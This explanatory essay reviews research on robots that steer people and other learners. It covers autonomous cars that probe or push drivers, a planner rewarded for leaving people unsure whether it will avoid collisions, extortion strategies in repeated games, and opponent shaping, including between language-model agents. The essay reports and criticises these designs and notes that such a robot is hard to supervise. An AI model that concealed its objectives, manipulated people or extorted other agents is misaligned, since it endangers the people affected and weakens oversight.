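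Sadigh's planner used only the most probable response, which in this example amounts to setting $p$ to zero. She lists a probabilistic model among the necessary next steps, and warns that robots can endanger people by relying on inaccurate models learned from data. Her thesis also examines whether the system stays safe when she perturbs the learned reward.

A limit of 4.8% is far too lenient for a real road, since it would allow a crash in almost one merge in 21. The limit is so high because the table makes a crash only 20 times as bad as a successful merge is good. If engineers scored a crash at −5 million, the limit would fall to about one in a million. But to be 95% confident that drivers refuse that rarely, they would need to observe about three million merges without a refusal. A harsher penalty has no effect if the robot car's model sets $p$ to zero, so it makes the car more cautious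 only if the model uses a realistic probability of refusal.

In the table, merging is also a single irrevocable act. A real car can edge over, check whether the driver is slowing and pull back if she isn't. An error in the model is therefore less dangerous while the car still has room to retreat.

### Acting in order to find out

A car can also learn what kind of driver it is dealing with by edging over. Sadigh's thesis describes a car that nudges towards the next lane to test the driver's reaction, and Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues describe one that inches forward at an intersection to see whether it can go. They report that a car estimates a driver's style or attention much better by probing like this than by watching alone.

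A robot car cannot learn what another driver wants by watching her if she would behave the same way whatever she wanted. Suppose she is following the robot car at 20 metres per second and is equally likely to want to drive at 20 or 25. She will drive at 20 either way, so her speed does not show which she prefers. Now suppose the robot car speeds up, and a driver who wants 25 has a 90% chance of speeding up too, while one who wants 20 has a 10% chance. If she speeds up, the probability that she wants 25 rises from 50% to 90%.

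Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, built a planner that looks for such actions. It keeps a list of 30 possible desired speeds or following distances, with a probability for each, and chooses actions that it predicts will change those probabilities the most. If $b_0$ is the present set of probabilities and $b_T$ is the predicted set at the end of the planning horizon, it maximises the expected value of

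$$D_{\text{JS}}[b_0, b_T]$$

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The robot car alternates between five seconds of watching and five seconds of probing.

In a simulation, the robot car drove in front of a driver to find out how fast she wanted to travel. Her preferred speed was 25 metres per second. After 50 seconds, the robot car's most likely estimate was 23.56, while a car that only watched settled on 19.86. Wang and colleagues had set the robot car to influence only drivers who wanted to exceed 23 metres per second, so its estimate was just high enough. It then slowed down and blocked the driver so that she would move to the faster lane, which raised her speed by about 20%.

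In a second simulation, both cars had to leave a lane that was ending, and the robot car merged first and slowed down to make a gap for the human driver. It estimated her preferred following distance at about 48 metres by probing and about 109 metres by watching. The average on a real US highway at that speed is about 42 metres. With the better estimate from probing, the robot car needed to open a smaller gap, which reduced total acceleration and braking by about 40% for the robot car, 14% for the human's car and 38% for the surrounding traffic.

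No people took part in either test. A standard car-following formula controlled the "human" car, and that car's driving style never changed. These figures also leave out the burden that probing places on a real driver, who has to put up with the car ahead speeding up and slowing down for no visible reason.

Robots that work alongside people can probe less intrusively. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, study a robot that helps a person cook without knowing which of 30 recipes the person has in mind. The robot tries to bring about critical decision points, which are situations where people with different goals would do different things next. To find them, it calculates

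$$M(s,H) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar\pi_i(\cdot \mid s,H),\ \bar\pi_j(\cdot \mid s,H)\big)$$

where $s$ is the state of the kitchen, $H$ is the history of actions so far, and $\bar\pi_i$ gives the probability of each next action if the person is making recipe $i$. $D$ measures how much two such predictions differ, and the sum covers every pair of recipes. A high total means that the person's next action will be informative.

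Suppose the recipe could be either a salad or a stew. The robot fetches the ingredients that both dishes need and leaves the person to add the kale, either to the bowl for a salad or to the pan for a stew. By doing the jobs common to both dishes, the robot leaves the person mainly with jobs that reveal which one they are making. The robot influences the person by changing the available options, as in Lorini and Sartor's example of the fruit, but fetching shared ingredients is also useful whichever dish the person is making.

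In simulation, a recipe took 18.7 steps on average when nobody made a mistake. The pair needed 0.70 extra steps with Ghose and colleagues' planner, and 7.02 with a planner that only maximised information, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues' work on probing drivers. They needed 9.46 extra steps with a version that ignored the history of actions, and 11.0 with a planner that updated its estimate of the goal but did not steer the person. The planner that maximised information did badly because, in trying to learn the goal quickly, it often took specific actions that suited the wrong recipe.

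Ghose and colleagues also ran two trials on a real robot arm, with one of the researchers playing the human in both. Their planner needed one extra step in one trial and three in the other, while the alternatives needed between seven and ten. The method assumes that the robot has a complete list of the person's possible goals and that the person never switches goals. These conditions are easier to meet with a set of 30 recipes than in a home.

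In a hide-and-seek test of the planner, the robot seeker caught a hider sooner by steering the hider towards critical decision points than by exploring at random or closing in whenever the hider was visible. The same calculation can therefore help the person whose goal it reveals, as when the robot works out the cook's recipe, or harm them, as when it works out where the hider is going.

### Rearranging a whole road

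*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) uses Sadigh's planner to fit more cars onto a road. Robot cars can follow one another closely in a group called a platoon, but a human driver needs a longer gap, and so does a robot car behind a human driver. Robot cars scattered at random through traffic therefore lose much of the road space they could save by following one another.

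In one example, cars are 4 metres long, with gaps of 11 metres between two robot cars and 30 metres everywhere else. If half the cars in a lane are robots in random order, a quarter of the gaps are short and each car takes up 29.25 metres on average. If all the robot cars are together, half the gaps are short and the average falls to 24.5 metres, so a kilometre of lane holds about 41 cars instead of 34. Lazar and colleagues prove that rearranging the traffic can raise capacity by at most about 20% for these lengths, whatever the share of robot cars, and cannot more than double it for any lengths. Under a common model of congestion, a 20% increase in capacity would cut congestion delay by about half.

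The robot cars first move to their assigned lanes. If a gap is small, they merge into it and rely on human drivers to slow down. They then clear human drivers out of the robot-only lanes. A robot car moves in front of a human driver and slows down until the driver grows impatient and changes lanes. Finally, the robot cars form platoons in any lane they still share with people.

Lazar and colleagues simulated 20 cars on a two-lane road, and the road's capacity mostly fell between the theoretical values for unarranged and perfectly arranged traffic. Capacity came close to the perfectly arranged value when there were few robot cars, but stayed nearer the unarranged value when there were many, because each robot car planned around only one human and treated every other car's actions as fixed. Even with this simplification, the nested optimisation took so much computation that the researchers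 ran it on a computing cluster. The simulated humans maximised a learned reward, so the study doesn't show how real drivers would react if robot cars kept braking in front of them to move them out of a lane.

Unlike a single merge, this approach may save time for everyone on the road, including the drivers whom the robot cars slow down. But those drivers bear the immediate inconvenience without being asked.

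### Cars that wait and cars that push

The main argument for planning around people's reactions is that a car that assumes nobody will make room must wait for a gap that already exists. Wang and colleagues point out that in dense traffic such a car may slow almost to a stop until everyone else has passed, which also holds up the human driver behind it. Other drivers also find its behavior hard to interpret, because when it hesitates they cannot tell whether it is giving way or has failed to notice an opening. Sadigh argues that cars that plan to influence others are more assertive and efficient, and in many settings safer.

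*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compares three kinds of robot car in a virtual reality experiment with human drivers, at intersections where it is unclear who should yield. One car always yielded, one never did, and one responded to the other driver in ways based on data from human drivers. People reported better experiences with the responsive car, so by their account always yielding is not the most considerate policy. But a car can respond to people without trying to change what they do, so the result supports responsiveness more clearly than it supports influence.

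The payoffs in the merge example can also favour assertiveness. If a point is worth the same to the robot car and the driver, merging gives a total of 4 and waiting a total of 2, so the robot car gains more by merging than the driver loses.

However, that isn't why the robot car merges. The planner uses the driver's reward to predict what she will do, but gives it no weight when choosing the robot car's actions. If she refuses with probability $p$, merging produces an expected total of $4 - 204p$, which exceeds the total of 2 from waiting only if $p$ is below about 1%. Between 1% and 4.8%, the robot car merges even though the two of them would do better on average if it waited. Designers can add the driver's reward or a penalty for influence to the robot car's own reward, but the basic method includes neither.

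The method also relies on other people giving way. The more a driver wants to avoid a crash, the more reliably she brakes and the safer it is to cut in front of her. A better model of human drivers would reduce collisions by identifying those who won't yield, but it would also lead the robot to cut in front of cautious drivers more often.

Even cautious drivers may eventually stop yielding, and others may start to plan as the robot car does, assuming it will brake if they hold their speed. If a driver and the robot car both plan this way, the car merges, the driver holds her speed, and each loses 100.

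## How influence changes when people learn from it

Sadigh's planner predicts that a driver will respond to a merge the same way the first time and the thirtieth. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption by having people meet the same simulated robot car 36 times. The car slowed them down at first, but they learned to ignore it or get round it.

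### Thirty-six encounters with one car

Each participant met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout. The car used leader-follower planning and treated every encounter as a separate game. Its reward at each moment was

$$r_R = -v_H - 10c$$

where $v_H$ is the speed of the participant's car and $c$ is 1 if the two cars collide and 0 otherwise. The formula contains no safe speed, so the robot car earned more the slower the participant went, and would have earned most if she had reversed. Participants earned points for making progress, staying on the road and not crashing. The robot car's human model assumed that a collision cost them 100, ten times what it cost the car.

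Forty-five people online watched an animation of the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. Another ten drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured how far they got. These ten first practised without the robot car until they reached expert-level scores, so their later gains probably did not come from getting used to the controls.

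The table compares each participant's first encounter with the last. Negative values mean that people passed more often, or got further, at the end.

| Setting | Online, choice to pass (45 people) | Simulator, distance covered (10 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Z = −4.583, p < .001 | t(9) = −2.4, p < .05 |
| Intersection | Z = −3.838, p < .001 | t(9) = −3.1, p < .05 |
| Roundabout | Z = −1.155, p = .248 | t(9) = −5.6, p < .001 |
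| All three | Z = −5.798, p < .001 | t(29) = −5.952, p < .001 |

The roundabout was an exception only in the online study, where people rarely yielded even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. The car therefore had little influence to lose. In the simulator, the roundabout produced the clearest change of all. This may be because the simulator measured distance covered, which can show a driver passing a little faster each time, while the online study only recorded a choice between two options.

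The simulator results imply large effects, but the estimates are very imprecise because there were only ten drivers. Dividing each t value by the square root of the number of drivers gives an average change of about 0.8 standard deviations on the highway, 1.0 at the intersection and 1.8 at the roundabout.

### Why a driver stops braking

In the merge with payoffs described earlier, the driver gets −1 if she brakes for the robot car and −100 if they crash. Suppose the car actually pulls back whenever she holds her speed, in which case she gets 2. If she thinks it will pull back with probability $q$, holding her speed has an expected payoff of

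$$2q - 100(1-q) = 102q - 100$$

This is better than braking once $q$ exceeds about 97%. At first she has no reason to be so confident, so she brakes. If she sees the car retreat often enough, her confidence passes 97% and she stops braking, so the merge no longer works.

The same calculation shows that the car could keep its influence as long as she thinks there is at least about a 3% chance that it will hit her.

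### Making the robot harder to predict

As a remedy, Sagheb and colleagues tried three ways of making the robot less predictable in 2022. The simplest adds random noise to the robot's planned actions, within limits meant to prevent crashes. Another rewards the robot for following a trajectory unlike its earlier ones, based on the distance to the most similar trajectory in its memory.

The most effective method keeps people unsure of the robot's objective. It splits the robot's reward into a task part, such as slowing the driver, and a coordination part, such as avoiding a collision. The person has a belief $b^i$ about the coordination part, based on all the encounters before number $i$. The robot assumes that she updates it by

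$$b^{i+1} \propto b^i \cdot \exp(R_R)$$

so that a possible objective becomes more credible to her if the robot's behaviour would have scored well under it. The robot then maximises

$$R_R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_R(s^t, u_R^t, u_H^t) + \lambda H(b^{i+1})$$

where $s^t$ is the state of the road, $u_R^t$ and $u_H^t$ are the two parties' actions, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In words, the robot collects its ordinary reward for this encounter plus a bonus for leaving the person uncertain about its objective before the next one. The designer sets the size of the bonus through $\lambda$.

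Suppose a driver is 95% sure that the robot car avoids collisions. The entropy of her belief is about 0.20. If she instead thought it equally likely that the car does or doesn't, the entropy would be about 0.69, the maximum for two options. With $\lambda$ at 10, the car would give up as much as 4.9 points of ordinary reward to move her from the first belief to the second.

In simulation, this method slowed all five kinds of artificial driver more than ordinary leader-follower planning or added noise did. Two of the five imitated real drivers from the simulator study, one based on their first four highway encounters and the other on their last four.

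In the test with people, eleven participants walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while a drone repeatedly flew across their path. The drone was rewarded for forward speed and penalized for collisions, so it gained when people let it go first. Each participant encountered a drone with the ordinary planner 25 times and one with the uncertainty bonus 25 times. The ordinary drone always gave way when the person came within a fixed distance. The drone with the bonus switched at random between a shorter distance and a longer one.

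The ordinary drone spent significantly more time backing up to let people through ($t(327)=13.02$, $p<.001$), a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations per encounter. That statistic is calculated as if the encounters were independent, although they came from only 11 people. Its 327 degrees of freedom also imply 328 pairs of encounters, but 11 people meeting each drone 25 times would give 275.

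The drone study is weaker evidence about learning than the driving study. The ordinary drone backed up more in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference was not significant ($t(10)=-1.45$, $p=.09$). The researchers also did not test a drone that always used the shorter distance, so some of the unpredictable drone's advantage may have come from flying closer to people on some crossings rather than from their inability to guess when it would.

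### Hiding whether the robot will stop

The uncertainty bonus creates a safety problem. Sagheb and colleagues propose that a robot may "mislead" people about its objectives, and in their example, a car conceals whether avoiding collisions is one of them. A person crossing a drone's path most needs to know whether it will avoid hitting her. If she can't tell, she has to give way or risk a collision.

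The drone was penalized for collisions, so people were hesitating partly over a danger that its designers had tried to prevent. Because entropy is highest when belief is evenly divided, the bonus is also largest for undermining well-founded confidence. A robot with a perfect safety record would therefore gain the most reward by behaving as though it might not stop.

The robot would also be hard to supervise. A warehouse manager who saw a drone pass unusually close to a worker could not tell from its flight whether it was following this policy or had a faulty sensor. Its engineers could check the software, but the manager would have to decide immediately whether to ground the drone.

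### Planning around a changing person

In their 2025 framework, Sagheb and colleagues start from how people learn instead of from unpredictability. Their human model gives the driver a hidden strategy $z$, such as driving defensively or aggressively, and a hidden set of rules $\phi$ for changing that strategy:

$$a_H^t = \pi_H(s^t, z^t)$$
$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t)$$
$$\phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

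Here $a_R^t$ and $a_H^t$ are the robot's and the person's actions. In the first line, the driver's action depends on the situation and her current strategy. The function $g_s$ describes her short-term reaction, such as becoming defensive when a car cuts in. The function $g_l$ describes how that reaction changes. For example, she might speed up instead when the tenth car cuts in.

The robot can see where both cars are, but it must infer $z$ and $\phi$ from what the driver does. Suppose it starts with an 80% probability that she follows the rule "brake when cut off" and a 20% probability that she follows "speed up when cut off". It merges and she speeds up, which has a probability of 10% under the braking rule and 90% under the other. The robot now gives the speeding-up rule a probability of about 69%. It may stay in its lane next time, because another merge would probably fail and would teach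 her to resist.

This kind of problem is called a mixed-observability Markov decision process, in which the planner can observe some of the relevant variables and must keep a probability distribution over the rest. An exact solution is rarely practical, so the software searches for a good approximate one. Leader-follower planning is a special case that leaves out $\phi$. Other planners track a hidden strategy but assume that the rules for changing it stay fixed.

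The researchers first tested the framework on simulated drivers who turned aggressive if the robot car had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters, and turned defensive again after a crash. Over 100 encounters, the new planner slowed these drivers more than leader-follower planning did ($t(99)=-10.73$, $p<.001$) and had fewer collisions ($t(99)=-16.01$, $p<.001$). However, a planner that learned how drivers respond to crashes could cause one to make the driver yield afterwards. The lower number of collisions suggests that this planner didn't do so, but only the collision penalty counted against it.

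One of the 2025 paper's two studies with people, which used a drone and 11 participants, is the 2022 experiment reported again with the same results, so it adds no new evidence and has the same safety problem. The paper now presents the experiment's uncertainty bonus as a simplified version of the framework in which $\phi$ stands for the person's belief about the robot's reward.

The new study put 20 college-age people in the driving simulator. Each person encountered each of three robot cars 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One car used leader-follower planning, another used the same planning with added noise, and the third used the full framework. All three had the same reward as in the 2022 driving experiment.

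All three cars slowed people at first, but only the one using the full framework kept doing so. Drivers made less progress against it than against either of the other cars in both settings ($p<.001$ for each comparison). The overall statistics imply that the choice of planner explained about 14% of the variation in progress on the highway ($F(1,599)=97.7$) and 4% at the intersection ($F(1,599)=25.9$), after setting aside average differences between encounters. The car using the full framework also had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection. On the highway, it had about as many as the car with added noise ($p=.87$).

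The 599 in those statistics again comes from counting encounters (20 people times 30) as if each were a separate person, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Sixteen of the 20 participants were men, and 16 had played racing games. Each encounter involved only one robot and one person. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation grows rapidly with more people, since the planner needs a separate $z$ and $\phi$ for each. They don't yet know which simplifications would work.

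### Does the new planner still hide its objective?

The full framework has no bonus for uncertainty, so it doesn't require a robot to conceal whether it avoids collisions. A robot could keep its influence by using it sparingly, merging only when the driver is likely to yield.

Drivers rated the car using the full framework as harder to predict than the leader-follower car ($p<.05$) or the one with added noise ($p<.001$). Sagheb and colleagues see this as part of how the framework works, since people who can anticipate a robot can plan around it. The framework removes the instruction to hide the robot's objective, but if a person's learning reduces the robot's future reward, a planner that models that learning still has an incentive to obstruct it. The survey measured whether drivers found the car's response predictable, not whether they expected it to avoid a crash, so it can't show which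 kind of uncertainty they felt.

Influence can also last when people fully understand it. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), people played 20 rounds of an online game in which two cars approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Each round paid 13 cents, less a cent for every two seconds the player took. The robot car backed off if a player drove onto the bridge out of turn. For some players, it then sounded its horn and blocked the bridge for 18 seconds in the next round, which cut the player's pay for that round to about 2 cents.

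All 16 players who took the robot's turn in the group without punishment did so again, compared with 17 of 31 in the group with punishment ($p=.0016$). One player wrote that whatever the tactic gained was "quickly lost in the next round". Cooper and colleagues found, anecdotally, that people didn't understand the car's behaviour without the horn. They could not separate the horn's effect from the delay's. On a real bridge, the delay would also punish everyone waiting behind the offender. But the car kept its influence by making its response clear, the opposite of the 2022 remedy.

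Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, give a mathematical reason why clarity can pay. In their model, a pedestrian meets the same car repeatedly and judges how likely it is to stop from how often it has stopped before. The car may earn less than it would if she knew its policy. For a fully rational pedestrian who has a clear best response to that policy, the expected loss at encounter $k$ is at most

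$$\frac{\nu(x)}{d(x)\sqrt{k-1}}, \qquad \nu(x)=\sqrt{\sum_i x_i(1-x_i)}$$

where $x_i$ is the probability that the car takes action $i$, and $d(x)$ measures how far its policy is from one that would change her best response. The term $\nu(x)$ measures randomness. It is about 0.71 for a car that stops half the time, 0.42 for one that stops nine times in ten and 0 for one that always stops. A completely consistent car therefore loses nothing after the first encounter. Karabag and colleagues also report that less random policies earned a simulated car more when it interacted with real people.

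These results are consistent with the 2022 experiments because the settings differ. In the driving study, the robot car earned points for the same outcomes that lost participants points, so anything they learned about it helped them resist. By contrast, when a car is going to stop for a pedestrian, both benefit if the pedestrian can tell. Concealment helps a robot most when its influence makes people worse off, so a designer who finds that a robot needs to be unpredictable should ask why people would resist it if they understood it.

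### Whether people can protect themselves

The driving experiment can be read as reassuring. If people stop responding to a pushy car within a dozen encounters, influence that harms them may wear off without regulation.

This speed is misleading, however, because participants met an identical car repeatedly in one session and had a running score to show them what worked. A commuter who merges beside such a car once a week would need almost three months to have 12 encounters, and she would have to recognise it each time. A software update could then make what she had learned out of date. Visitors, children and people who rarely drive might never learn how the car behaves.

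People also adapt in different directions. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), every driver who noticed a difference in the automated vehicles' behaviour reported responding to it, but some responded by leaving more space or waiting for the other vehicle to act first. One became more cautious when the other vehicle seemed more reckless. These responses make it easier for a vehicle that drives assertively to influence them. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes earlier research in which only aggressive and moderate drivers became more aggressive around automated vehicles. If that pattern holds, the people who escape an automated vehicle's influence will mostly be those who were already willing to push back, and cautious drivers will yield to them as well as to automated vehicles.

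People can also go from resisting an autonomous system to exploiting it. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses Waymo's road recordings to compare 706 cut-ins by human drivers in front of a Waymo car with 3,172 in front of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. The difference remained at similar speeds (7.51 against 9.25 metres).

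The evidence on danger is mixed. Gaps under 10 metres were more common in front of the Waymo car (68.0% against 51.8%), but gaps under 5 metres were less common (9.1% against 14.4%). In 91.4% of cases the driver cutting in was going at least as fast as the Waymo car, so the gap wasn't closing at that moment, but it can close soon afterwards. In one reconstructed case, the driver braked after cutting in, and at one point the Waymo car would have hit the other car 1.1 seconds later if both had kept their speeds.

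The recordings show how drivers treat a car with a reputation for caution, but they don't follow individual drivers over time, so they can't show that anyone learned to cut in closer. Waymo cars also tend to leave more room ahead, which may invite cut-ins. Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether robot cars should vary their behaviour a little to discourage exploitation, as long as they still avoid collisions. This use of unpredictability is easier to defend than the 2022 remedy, because a car can vary when it lets people in without making them wonder whether it will hit them.

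Nobody has yet fully measured how much more aggressively people drive as they adapt to autonomous cars that influence them. Sagheb and colleagues warn that cars which keep merging in front of people may make them more aggressive, but they only illustrate this change and program it into simulated drivers. Their human participants yielded less and got further, which could reflect aggression or better anticipation. The distinction matters to other road users because accelerating to close a gap and keep one's place makes a crash more likely, whereas changing lanes early to avoid a robot car harms nobody.

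Adaptation also works best against a robot that doesn't adapt in return. In the 2025 study, drivers learned to get round the leader-follower car, but after 30 encounters in each setting they were still slowing down or giving way to the car with the full framework. A company could increase its cars' advantage by pooling what the whole fleet observes, since each driver learns only from her own encounters.

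## Influencing other machines that learn

The drivers who learned to get past a pushy robot car changed their policies in response to its behavior. Robots that learn also change their policies, by a fixed rule. After a batch of encounters, the software shifts the policy in whichever direction would have earned more reward. Another machine can therefore affect what a robot does next month by changing which actions earn it reward this month. Researchers call this opponent shaping, which means choosing actions for their effect on what another system will learn, whether or not that system is a rival.

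*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the technique. It describes how a company might periodically train a new policy on data from its fleet of autonomous cars and send that policy out to the cars. If another company's cars kept cutting in and never backed off, the first company's data would include cases where holding speed ended badly, and its next policy would yield more often.

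### A bargain that suits a learner

Suppose two companies' delivery robots, X and Y, meet every day in a narrow corridor. If both give way, they take turns and earn 3 points each. If one pushes ahead while the other gives way, the first earns 5 and the second 0. If both push, they jam for a while and earn 1 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which giving way is "cooperating" and pushing is "defecting". In a single meeting, each robot earns more by pushing, whatever the other does, so both push and earn 1 each instead of 3.

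Repeated meetings allow each robot to respond to the last one. The best-known way to do so is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move. Two robots that use it always score about the same. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player can also impose an unequal split. If $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the robots' average scores, X can choose a strategy that guarantees

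$$s_X - 1 = \chi\,(s_Y - 1)$$

whatever Y does. The number $\chi$ is the extortion factor. With a factor of 3, X's surplus over the 1 point it would get from mutual pushing is always three times Y's. X needs to remember only the last meeting, and a longer memory does not help Y escape. One strategy that does this is as follows.

| Last meeting | Points (X, Y) | X's surplus minus 3 × Y's surplus | Chance that X gives way next |
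|---|---|---|---|
| Both gave way | 3, 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| X gave way, Y pushed | 0, 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| X pushed, Y gave way | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both pushed | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

To see why it works, count giving way as 1 and pushing as 0. The chance in the last column then differs from X's previous move by 1/26 of the number in the third column. After both give way, for example, the chance falls from 1 to 22/26, or 11/13. Over a long series of meetings these rises and falls must average zero, because X can't give way more and more often forever. The third column must therefore also average zero, which makes X's average surplus three times Y's.

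If Y always pushes, the two robots jam and earn 1 each. If Y always gives way, X gives way in 7 meetings out of 11 and pushes in the other 4. Y then averages 21/11, or about 1.91, and X averages 41/11, or about 3.73, which is 0.91 and 2.73 more than they earn when jammed. A robot that adjusts its policy only to raise its own score will therefore learn to give way every time, although X gets most of the benefit.

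X cannot demand everything, though. As the factor grows, X's best score approaches 4.33 and Y's falls towards 1, at which point Y gains nothing by cooperating. Press and Dyson also simulated a factor of 5 against a player that improved its score in small steps. In all ten runs the player ended up cooperating, and scored 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. They did not prove that every such player would cooperate.

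Another of their strategies lets X fix Y's score at any level from 1 to 3. By slowly raising and lowering that level, X could reward Y for any habit X chose, such as a pattern in Y's last 1,000 moves.

A partner that understands what is happening can also refuse to give way, which leaves both worse off, to try to make X lower its demand. Press and Dyson note that this fails if X has fixed its strategy. A simple machine that cannot reconsider its strategy is therefore a more effective extortioner than one that can.

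People do not always refuse extortion either. The experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* paired people with computer programs. Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that unbending strategies can foster fairness, but this would require the extortioner to still be learning.

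### Planning for the partner's next lesson

Press and Dyson found their strategies by algebra. Foerster and colleagues wanted a learning system to find such strategies by itself, and called their method LOLA, after the paper's title. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ the total reward each can expect. An ordinary or "naive" learner changes $\theta^1$ to raise $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$, as if the partner's policy would stay as it is. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise its value *after* the partner's next learning step, $\Delta\theta^2$. For a small step, that value is approximately

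$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for a slope, so the last term is the size of the partner's step times how much each bit of that step is worth to agent 1. If the partner is a naive learner, it moves in the direction that raises its own value, at a learning rate $\eta$:

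$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

Substituting this step and differentiating with respect to $\theta^1$ gives the direction in which the LOLA agent changes its policy:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

The first term is ordinary learning. The second term multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a change in the partner's policy by how much agent 1's policy changes the direction of the partner's learning. This second term resembles the indirect term in Sadigh's leader-follower planner, except that agent 1 affects what the partner learns instead of its next move.

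Suppose robot B lets robot A through with probability $y$, and A returns the favour with probability $x$. Each robot gains 3 by getting through and loses 1 by letting the other through, so their expected payoffs are $V^A = 3y - xy$ and $V^B = 3xy - y$. If $x$ and $y$ are both 0.5, the slope of $V^A$ with respect to $x$ is $-y$, or −0.5, so a naive learner in A's position learns to return fewer favours. Once $x$ falls below one third, B loses on average by letting A through and learns to stop.

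Now suppose A uses LOLA and B's learning rate is 0.1. A gains $3-x$, or 2.5, for each unit by which $y$ rises, and each unit of $x$ adds 3 to B's incentive to raise $y$. The extra term is $0.1 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 0.75$, which brings the total to +0.25. A therefore learns to return *more* favours, only because doing so teaches B to be helpful.

However, A is not being generous. If B already lets A through every time, the first term becomes −1 and the total −0.25, so A starts to do fewer favours.

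Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost constant defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and their play was consistent with tit-for-tat 81% of the time. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent scored −1.28 against a naive learner. The naive learner scored −1.54, which was still better than the −1.99 it scored against another naive learner.

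These agents had exact access to each other's policies, which competing companies would not normally give each other. In a harder test, the Coin Game, two agents move around a grid and gain a point for any coin they pick up. Each agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's policies took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When each agent had to estimate the other's policy from its behaviour, the figure fell to about 60%. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

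### Looking further than one step

LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead and has to assume how the partner learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) avoids both limits by treating the partner's whole course of learning as a game. In each move of this "meta-game", the shaper chooses a policy for an entire episode of the ordinary game. The two agents play the episode, the partner updates its policy, and the shaper chooses again. The shaper's reward is its total over all the episodes (100 in the simple games), so it can accept an early loss if that teaches the partner to act in ways that earn the shaper more later.

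The shaper learns by trial and error which sequences of policies work, without a formula for how its partner learns. In simple games it can see the partner's current policy, and in larger ones it works from a record of past play. Against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, it discovered the kind of extortion that Press and Dyson had derived. It also learned to exploit LOLA agents. But *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that the same method led a naive partner in the Coin Game to cooperate, which benefited both.

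Advantage alignment is simpler to compute. An action's advantage, $A$, is how much better it turns out for an agent than that agent's average prospects at that moment. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at time $t$ with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t$$

where $\gamma$ gives less weight to distant events and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. The sum in brackets shows how well things have recently gone for agent 1. If they have gone well, training favours actions that help agent 2, and if they have gone badly, it favours actions that hurt agent 2.

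The adjustment leads to a form of reciprocity. For example, agent 1 might lose half a point by letting another robot, agent 2, through, while agent 2 gains one point. With $\beta\gamma$ at 0.5 and a recent total of +2, the adjusted advantage is $-0.5 + 0.5 \times 2 \times 1 = 0.5$, so agent 1 learns to let agent 2 through. With a recent total of −2, the adjusted advantage is −1.5, so agent 1 learns to refuse.

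*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) adapted advantage alignment to language models. Ordinary training made every model they tried greedy, even though the models tended to cooperate at first. Advantage alignment produced models that cooperated with each other but punished greedy players, and a naive learner trained against a fixed copy of such a model failed to exploit it. The method needs both agents' advantages, but only during training. A company can supply these when it trains two of its own robots together, but it would not know the advantages of a competitor's robot.

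### Language models that shape each other

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) report what they call the first study of opponent shaping between language-model agents. Their method, ShapeLLM, builds on Lu and colleagues' meta-game. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and made each move by producing a single token, such as "C" or "D".

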